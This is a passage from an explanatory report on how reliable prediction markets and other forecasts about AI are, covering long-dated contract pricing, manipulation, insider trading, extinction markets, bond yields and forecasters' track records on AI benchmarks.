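### Money tied up for years

Someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay at most 82 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 in five years, because 82 cents would grow to $1 in that time. If a trader is sure that an event won't happen and "yes" costs 10 cents, buying "no" for 90 cents would earn only about 2% a year, less than the trader could earn elsewhere. The bet becomes worthwhile only when "yes" costs more than 18 cents, so a price of 15 cents could persist even if every well-informed trader were certain of "no".

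The table shows how high the "yes" price can go, in cents, before a trader who is certain of "no" has a financial reason to correct it. The last column assumes that the platform pays interest on the current value of the trader's position, which rises towards $1 as the payout approaches.

| Time until payout | No interest, trader can earn 4% elsewhere | No interest, trader can earn 10% elsewhere | 4% interest, trader can earn 10% elsewhere |
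|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 years | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 years | 18 | 38 | 24 |
| 10 years | 32 | 61 | 43 |

The limit falls as the payout approaches. In the first column, a contract's price could fall from 18 cents to 8 cents over three years without any news, and an observer might mistake the drop for growing doubt about the event.

Buyers also lose by waiting, but much less than sellers, because at a price of 10 cents a buyer ties up 10 cents and a seller ties up 90. In Page and Clemen's model, if traders value $1.10 at the end of the contract the same as $1 today, only people who put the chance above 11% will buy at 10 cents, and only people who put it below 1% will sell. Everyone in between stays out. Most of these missing traders think the price is too high, so the price stays above the chance traders give the event.

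On Intrade, Page and Clemen found the pattern their model predicts, with prices too close to 50 cents. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. For political contracts the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before the result than closer to it. Le also found a stronger bias further ahead in more recent Kalshi data, where b averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead.

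Prices might also improve over time simply because more information arrives, which Page and Clemen don't rule out. Their model also implies that when banks pay 5% interest, nobody should trade a contract above 95 cents or below 5 cents a year before it pays out, yet people did. They may have traded for fun, or to use the price to influence what other people believed. The longest-running market in the data lasted 649 days, so figures for five or ten years come from arithmetic, not observed outcomes.

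### Do platforms pay interest now?

Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on money traders have committed. Intrade did so only for balances above $20,000, and its long-term prices were still biased. Kalshi now pays interest on open positions as well as cash. The rate started at 4.05% and was 3.50% in March 2026, according to Kalshi's help page. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a vendor's blog post, puts it at 3.25% by the middle of the year.

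Polymarket pays a 4% annual yield only on certain markets. The first ones included the 2028 US presidential election and leadership changes in Russia, China and other countries, according to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*. A long-dated contract on another subject may earn no yield.

Interest helps most when it matches what traders could earn elsewhere, and skilled traders can often earn more by reinvesting the same money. Page and Clemen point out that someone who makes 2% per trade earns over 10% from five trades in a row, so 4% interest won't persuade them to lock money away for a year. Both companies can also change their rates at any time, so a trader who buys a five-year contract can't count on five years of interest.

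### Can manipulators hold a price in place?

A manipulator who buys "yes" at 30 cents when the true chance is 10% loses 20 cents per contract on average, and whoever takes the other side gains the same amount. That profit should attract traders who push the price back. Page and Clemen cite three experimental studies, one using real racetrack bets, in which markets withstood manipulation, but also a successful manipulation on the Iowa exchange. The rich trader whom Rothschild and Sethi studied on Intrade also partly succeeded.

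Thin and distant markets offer less protection against manipulation. Taking the other side of the manipulator's bet costs 70 cents and pays $1 with 90% probability, an expected return of 29%. That is an excellent investment if the contract settles next week. If it settles in five years, the return is only about 5% a year, and the trader still has a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole stake. Traders are therefore less likely to oppose a manipulator who keeps a five-year price too high. If they can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, a manipulator could hold the five-year price of an event that is sure not to happen anywhere below 18 cents without making it worthwhile to bet against them.

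Participants can sometimes influence the event they are betting on. Page and Clemen note that a company's internal market can tempt employees to bring about the outcome they have bet on. The price may then be an accurate forecast, but the market has changed the probability of the outcome.

### How much of the volume is real?

Wash trading is trading with oneself or a partner to make a market look busy. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* screened Polymarket for wallets that traded mostly with very few others. It flagged 17.7% of wallets, but their purchases made up only 3.9% of the money spent.

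The screen can err in both directions, so the true figure could be above or below 3.9%. It flags newcomers who have traded only once, because they have dealt with a single other wallet, and this probably inflates the share of wallets flagged. It misses a person who spreads trades evenly among five wallets of their own, because each wallet's index is 0.25 and the screen starts at 0.5.

Wash trades need not move a price, but they mislead people who use volume to judge whether a price deserves trust.

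### Checking a price before using it

An imaginary contract last traded at 12 cents, has had $9,000 of total trading and has four years to run, on a platform that pays no interest. The cheapest "yes" on offer costs 16 cents, and a seller can get at most 8 cents.

The spread turns the 12% forecast into a range from 8% to 16%. The order book also shows how much money is available at each price, which is a better guide than total volume because total volume includes wash trades and old trades. If $50 would buy everything offered at 16 cents, a single casual buyer could raise the price.

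Low total volume is still a useful warning. This contract has attracted about as much money as the average House district did in 2024. High volume is less reassuring, since longshots were overpriced in busy markets too. A sudden jump in price or volume without news may be a sign of manipulation, especially if the price soon falls back.

Time to payout matters most here. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, even one who is certain of "no" has no reason to sell "yes" below about 14.5 cents. The last price, 12 cents, is under that limit, so it is consistent with both a 10% chance and a nearly impossible event. If the subject is politics, Le's figures for contracts more than a month from closing would convert 12 cents to a probability of about 3%.

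The price is more useful for judging how high the chance could be. Anyone who put the chance above roughly 19% would have expected to gain by buying at 16 cents, even after allowing for the four-year wait. Nobody had taken that offer, which suggests the chance is lower, but the evidence is weak because few people may have been looking.

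## Do prediction markets on AI meet the conditions for accuracy?

Kalshi's 2024 presidential market attracted a great deal of money from professional traders, its contracts paid out within weeks, and the winner was easy to identify. Traders could also compare the price with polls, bookmakers and other exchanges. Among AI contracts, those on next month's model rankings come closest to these conditions, while those on artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a catastrophe fall far short.

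### What traders can bet on

Polymarket and Kalshi list contracts on model rankings, release dates, company decisions and AGI, and Manifold has play-money markets on many of the same subjects. The Polymarket figures below come from Polymarket Explorer's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, which republishes the exchange's trading data, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* and Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. The last row comes from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*

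| Contract | Date in 2026 | Price of "yes" | Volume | Traders | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June (Polymarket) | June | 85 cents | $1.82 million | Not given | A chatbot leaderboard |
| Google has the best model at the end of December (Polymarket) | July | 12 cents | $1,400 | Not given | A chatbot leaderboard |
| Anthropic is worth $1.50–1.75 trillion when it goes public (Polymarket) | 4 November | 66 cents | $68,000 | Not given | The company's market value |
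| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | June | 12 cents | $78,000 | 504 | A statement by OpenAI, or a consensus of credible reports |
| AGI exists before 2027 (Manifold) | May | 3% | 230,000 in play money | 309 | Manifold's moderators |

Kalshi's customers spent $168 million on the national result of the 2024 presidential election, about ninety times the volume of the June contract on Anthropic and more than 2,000 times that of the AGI contract. Sports markets are larger still, at billions of dollars a month. But the June contract attracted over three times as much money as the average Senate race on Kalshi in 2024.

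Trading in the AGI contract was sparse. The order book held offers worth $9,139, and the latest 25 entries in the trading record covered six days and totaled less than $300. Recent trades implied "yes" prices between 11.5 and 13.5 cents. With so little trading, a few hundred dollars can change the forecast that a newspaper quotes.

Contracts on the December ranking had almost no trading in July. Orrery shows $194 of trading on OpenAI and none on DeepSeek. Polymarket had also created placeholder contracts with names such as "Company B", which displayed a price of 50 cents although nobody had traded them. Anyone collecting prices automatically would have recorded each of these as a 50% chance of leading the ranking.

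### How short-dated contracts do

The monthly ranking contracts meet most of the conditions. They settle quickly and repeatedly, so traders soon learn whether they judged well. Their prices also respond to news. In June traders strongly favoured Anthropic, but by 13 October they gave Google a 70% chance for that month and Anthropic 23% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Meta's chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released its Muse Wonder models.

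Polymarket's rules for deciding which company has the "best AI model" are clear but narrow. They use Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, so a company could lead in research or coding and still lose. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives alphabetical order as the final tie-breaker, so Google would beat xAI if they were still tied.

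Kalshi has a contract on a different ranking, the coding average on the LiveBench leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December. In late August, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that contracts on Anthropic cost nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight gave it a median chance of 35%. Anyone who trusted the panel could have bought "no" for about 40 cents and expected 65 cents back, on average, four months later. Either few traders knew of the panel's forecast, or those who did thought it was wrong. The contract has not settled yet.

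The list of options also affects that contract's price. Kalshi offered contracts on nine companies, and all nine pay nothing if a company outside the list wins. The panel gave that outcome a 9.5% chance. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was already fifth on the leaderboard. If traders agree with the panel, the nine "yes" prices should add up to about 90 cents, and rescaling them to 100% would overstate every company's chance.

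Company and policy contracts do less well. On 4 November, buying "yes" on a $1.50–1.75 trillion value for Anthropic cost 68.3 cents, while selling it brought only 62.7 cents. For the $2.00–2.25 trillion bracket, the two prices were 11.1 and 3.2 cents, so the gap between them was larger than the 7% chance the site displayed. Two weeks later Anthropic went public. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. That is on the border between two brackets, so traders could forecast the value almost perfectly and still lose.

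Timing matters just as much. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called the figure too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore. It didn't report volume or spread, so readers couldn't tell whether thousands of traders or a handful had set the price. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an Ars Technica report from November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns. Someone who correctly expected the delay but bet on October would have been a few weeks too early.

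### Who decides whether AGI has arrived?

When a market's settlement rule is vague, traders have to forecast how it will be interpreted as well as whether the event will happen. The Polymarket contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI, whether or not anyone else agrees. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the rules name no single source to settle conflicting reports. Disputes go to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the outcome.

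Manifold's rule refers loosely to an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The user who created the market has left the site, so moderators will decide the outcome. One trader suggested that the price had fallen when people realised this, because moderators would be more cautious about declaring AGI. If so, the price fell for a reason unrelated to AI progress.

Because of these differences, AI markets also lack the fourth advantage of election markets, a comparable price elsewhere. The 12 cents on Polymarket and the 3% on Manifold concern different events, so both could be right, and a trader who bet on the gap could lose both bets. Even the Metaculus criteria are in dispute. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that meets those criteria AGI.

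### Can traders set their views on AI aside?

Crane and Strumpf's formula for the price error is s × ρ × Δ, so a wide selection gap (Δ) adds little error if traders barely project their own type onto others (ρ). Kalshi's heaviest election traders showed little sign of such projection.

Election traders can set aside their political preferences because preferring a candidate is different from predicting who will win. But a trader who thinks that AGI will arrive by 2030 has no separate preference to set aside, because that opinion is the forecast. The trader could defer to a survey of experts, but would then have little reason to trade.

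Suppose that people who follow AI closely fall into two equal groups. One sees a 40% chance of AGI by a certain year and the other sees 10%, so a balanced market would show 25%. If the first group supplies 70% of the money, it is overrepresented by 20 points (Δ = 20). Each extra point of money from that group raises the price by 0.3 points (s = 0.3) if traders bet fully in line with their group's view. Let ρ be the share of the difference between the groups' views that remains in their bets. At ρ = 1, the price is 31%, six points above the balanced price. At ρ = 0.08, Crane and Strumpf's estimate for heavy election traders, it is 25.5%.

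Nobody has measured ρ for AGI, and nobody knows which group supplies more of the money, so the error could go in either direction. The balanced figure of 25% could also be wrong. If both groups rely on the same misleading benchmarks and essays, the formula can give an error of zero even when the price implies a date that is off by years.

Election traders who bet on their politics lose money within weeks, and many of them then stop or learn. AGI traders learn less from their results. Polymarket Explorer lists $358,000 of volume and 1,000 traders for the market *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, where "yes" ended at 0.1 cents. People who had bet on an announcement in 2025 lost money, but that result is little evidence about who is right about 2030. An event with a 10% chance each year has a 73% chance of not happening for three years in a row. After three such years, the sceptics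 would have more money and more influence on the price, even if 10% had been the right figure all along.

### Why doesn't someone correct the price?

The best argument for trusting prices in AI prediction markets is that anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it. The same argument is made for election markets. In June, a trader who was sure that OpenAI wouldn't announce AGI in 2026 could buy "no" for 88 cents and make almost 14% in under seven months. Few safe investments pay as much, so the long wait that discourages traders in other AGI contracts was not an obstacle here.

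The obstacle was the market's small size. Even if $5,000 of "no" contracts had been available at 88 cents, the profit would have been about $680. A professional firm would spend more than that studying the settlement rule. Defenders of markets can reply that volume is low because few people think the price is far wrong, and that more money would arrive if it were. Volume alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since accurate prices and neglected ones both attract little trading.

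Traders can make money on AGI contracts before AGI arrives. Between February and November 2026, Metaculus' date for "general AI" moved from 2033 to 2030, so someone who had bought contracts on an early AGI in February could probably have sold them at a profit in November. This rewards people who anticipate evidence before others do. It also rewards people who guess which way opinion will move, and they can profit for years from a mistake that most traders share.

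The argument therefore depends on whether people who don't share the crowd's view bet enough money. That is plausible for a monthly ranking contract with over a million dollars of volume, but much less plausible for a market with 504 traders, many of whom bet a dollar or two at a time.

### Insiders

Insider trading is an extreme case in which who takes part matters more than how many, because one employee who knows the answer can improve a price's accuracy more than a thousand well-read outsiders can.

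In May 2026 US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, an information security engineer at Google, for allegedly using confidential company data to bet on what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* puts the profit at over $1.2 million and calls the allegations novel. Prosecutors say he traded as "AlphaRaccoon" and bet that people such as the rapper Kendrick Lamar would appear in Google's annual search rankings (商傳媒, *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機*, 2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

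The case concerned search data, but staff at AI companies are in a similar position. In June, Polymarket users traded $225,000 on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by the 15th, and people at OpenAI presumably knew the plan. If one of them had traded on that knowledge, the price would have moved towards the truth, and outsiders who only wanted a forecast would have benefited.

Insiders make prices more accurate at other traders' expense. A market maker who keeps losing to insiders will widen the spread or leave, which makes the price less accurate when no insider is trading. Employees can also influence the outcome. An official OpenAI representative could settle the AGI contract with one statement, and would have a financial reason to make it if they held "yes" contracts.

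Exchanges have begun to push insiders out. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) also describes a soldier charged with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Kalshi now asks people in some sensitive markets to disclose their work background and has a whistleblower channel, according to 商傳媒. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) presents the effort as a race by the exchanges to protect their business. The rules make trading fairer, but if they work, prices in AI markets will depend more on outsiders.

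Inside information helps only with questions that someone inside a company can already answer. Staff who have seen an unreleased model know something about next month's ranking and perhaps about next year, but they have no confidential information that settles when AGI will arrive.

### Why a market can't price human extinction

A contract on human extinction can't work, even with unlimited money and perfect rules. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that nobody would be left to collect on a "yes" bet.

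Suppose a "yes" contract on human extinction costs 14 cents and a trader thinks extinction is 50% likely. If the trader buys "yes", they lose the 14 cents if humanity survives and win a dollar that no one can spend if it dies out. If they buy "no" for 86 cents, they receive a dollar if humanity survives, and the loss doesn't matter if it dies out. The trader should therefore prefer "no", as should someone who puts the risk at 1% or 90%. If everyone trades for profit, the price doesn't reflect their beliefs about the risk.

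The long wait also keeps profit-seeking traders from pushing the price of "yes" down to zero. A dollar paid in 2100 is worth only about 5.5 cents today to someone who can earn 4% a year, so even a person who is certain that humanity will survive wouldn't pay 86 cents for "no". If the market pays no interest on stakes, that person has no reason to bet against "yes" at a price below about 94 cents.

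Such markets exist anyway, mostly in play money. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists one on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, which stood at 14% in June 2026 with 814 traders and 4.2 million in play-money volume. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that these prices "trade more like opinion polls". If so, the 14% reflects the opinions of whoever chose to take part, weighted toward those who staked more play money. Manifold's users often have ties to communities that worry about AI, so the price can't represent the views of experts or the public.

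Errors that traders would quickly correct elsewhere also persist in these markets. A user commenting on a Manifold market about human extinction from any cause pointed out that its price was lower than that of a market on extinction caused by AI. Extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI, so its probability can't be lower.

People have tried to design markets that avoid the problem. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, traders predict what probability experts in 2100 will think people should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The market showed 38% with 17 traders. Winners could spend their winnings, but they would have to wait until 2100, and the experts might favor a lower probability because they would be living in a world where the catastrophe had not happened.

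Scrooge McDuck suggests betting on smaller disasters, which traders would survive, and extending the pattern to larger ones. In many kinds of disaster, each tenfold increase in size makes the event rarer by roughly the same factor. If there were a 10% chance of an AI accident that killed at least 1,000 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths halved the chance, the chance of an accident that killed everyone on Earth would be about 0.08%. The method's weakness is that it assumes extinction would be a very large accident. If a hostile superintelligence is a different kind of event, we can't estimate its likelihood from small accidents.

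*AI Doom Markets*, a post listing catastrophe contracts, acknowledges that many of them are not liquid and urges readers to trade more. More trading would improve the markets on smaller disasters, but it can't fix the ones on extinction.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Bond markets avoid the problem of too little money. Pension funds, insurers, governments and households trade in them, so their prices reflect the views of a far broader group than any AI forecast does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that these prices already contain a forecast about AI. EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the information available to investors.

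People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect AI to kill them have less reason to save too. In both cases borrowers must offer a higher interest rate to attract savings. In the standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

r = d + x + θg

where d is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption per year, and θ measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. If θ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds six points to the interest rate. Raising the yearly risk of extinction by one point adds one.

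Chow, Halperin and Mazlish saw two possible explanations for the low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans when they wrote. Either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating it and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) supported this reasoning with data linking higher growth expectations to higher long-term real rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) favored the first explanation, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 as evidence against AGI within 20 years.

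Bonds also solve part of the extinction problem. Nobody has to collect on a bet that humanity dies out, because fear of extinction would show up as a reluctance to lend. But savings are useful only if humanity survives, so someone who fears extinction might still save in case it doesn't happen.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Cheaper versions of today's goods would give people less reason to save, for example, but people who expected AI to produce expensive life-extending treatments might save more to afford them.

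It is unclear even whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Blockworks, a financial news outlet, compares two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca. In one, people race to invest before AI replaces their labour, and interest rates rise. In the other, AI that automates most work can lower interest rates even though growth accelerates.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined bond yields around 30 dates when leading companies released major models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Simple versions of the theory predict that yields rise on news of faster progress. Yet they fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus' forecast date for AGI moved earlier.

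In the standard model, the average fall in bond yields would mean that investors had cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

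The evidence that yields moved at all is moderate. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a fall this large would arise by chance about 4% or 8% of the time, depending on the test, after allowing for the many bonds examined. With 30 days on either side, the figures are 13% and 15%. The study also uses Metaculus to sort good news from bad, so its result partly depends on the few thousand people who forecast there.

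In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing in March 2026 why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates. One possible reason is that people who expect rapid growth own too small a share of the world's savings to move rates. Bond prices, like prediction market prices, weight opinions by money, and the bond market's breadth doesn't guarantee that investors have studied AI or agree with those who have.

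Company spending suggests much higher expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were on course to roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. But the people making these investment decisions run companies that sell AI, and they are forecasting profits rather than the date of AGI.

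Share prices are even harder to read as forecasts, because they can help cause what they seem to predict. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a spell of excessive optimism that raises share prices and funds investment. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy moves to a higher level of capital and stays there after the optimism fades. Otherwise, it falls back to where it started.

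## Which groups have been right about AI so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but well over a hundred shorter-range questions about AI have been resolved, and some organisers recorded who answered them. Most groups underestimated progress on tests of AI ability, and superforecasters and the public usually underestimated it the most.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions at the same time, so their forecasts can be compared directly. The outcomes of four of its AI questions are now known. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical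 Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to these outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further out every time.

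Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from specialists' tendency to expect a lot from their own subject.

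Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone at the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Both rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions were about. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, and perhaps beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

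Superforecasters had already done poorly in an earlier contest, in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters recruited through Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The contest and the tournament both included the MATH benchmark, so the superforecasters' errors in the two partly overlap.

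### Metaculus' disputed record

The Metaculus crowd did well in Steinhardt's contest, but analysts disagree about its wider record on AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with questions about events six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

The foundation's analyst checked where each true value fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasters don't tend to guess too high or too low, about half of the true values should land above the crowd's median. The analyst found no such tendency overall, but the crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the overestimates may not matter much, because one question type counted the world's top supercomputers, which mostly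 run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

The crowd beat an evenly spread guess on about 70% of the questions. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site (higher is better, and zero matches the evenly spread guess). Accuracy didn't depend on how far ahead people were forecasting or how many took part, but every question had at least 25 forecasters, and adding more beyond that may help little. On a smaller set of questions from 2019 and 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77. They may have been better forecasters or had easier questions.

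In March 2023 another analyst concluded that Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance, with a Brier score of 0.237 on a sample of questions, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Metaculus staff replied that the score over all 64 settled questions was 0.207. A second version of the forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined probability away from 50%, scored 0.182. The staff also ran a simulation in which the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

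Both readings can be true. A forecaster who correctly gave every event a 71% chance would expect to score about 0.206. Metaculus' result is therefore consistent with a crowd that judged its uncertainty well but could seldom say more than "probably" or "probably not". On numerical questions, the crowd's error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a guess that spread probability evenly across the range. A reader pointed out that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in scoring itself and asked for the data.

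Forecasters who now seem to underestimate the pace of AI progress may have slightly overestimated it five years ago. Open Philanthropy's analyst cites a July 2021 study of 64 settled questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that Metaculus users expected AI to advance faster than it did.

### Forecasts for 2025

The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest's survey on 2025 expected very rapid progress as a group. They came mainly through the publication's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who had some experience in AI, most had five years or less. Half of all forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

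| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
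| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The organisers updated some starting levels after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had raised the top FrontierMath score to 24%, so later respondents had an easier task.

The crowd's benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one clear miss on Cybench. Its forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. The three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. The forecasters also overestimated public worry about AI, expecting about three times as much as there was.

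Epoch AI then divided the forecasters by their views on human-level AI. People who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. The comparison includes few sceptics, since 90% of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2040.

A good result in one year didn't guarantee another. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, forecast in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In February a new model reached about 12 hours, more than double the previous record, and by March Cotra was guessing over 100 hours for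 the end of the year.

### The expert panel against events

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have underestimated progress on some of the same kinds of question. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The test was tiny, though. One commenter noted that the section had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one.

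In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. This exceeded the public's forecast and was less than 20 minutes short of the experts', with nearly eight months left in the year. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had forecast six hours and in October considered that on track. Reaching six hours would take one doubling after May, and time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra.

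The measure itself is uncertain, though. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the gap between three and six hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

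The panel's largest miss was in mathematics. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

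The event happened, so the experts' 60% forecast was respectable, with a Brier score of 0.16. But they were wrong about the timing. If they had thought the event equally likely in every month up to the end of 2040, their 60% would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 other AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

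Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts or the public on one LEAP question, which asked when AI systems would beat a 2024 team of superforecasters at forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that several models are statistically level with the 2024 team, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison.

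### Company leaders

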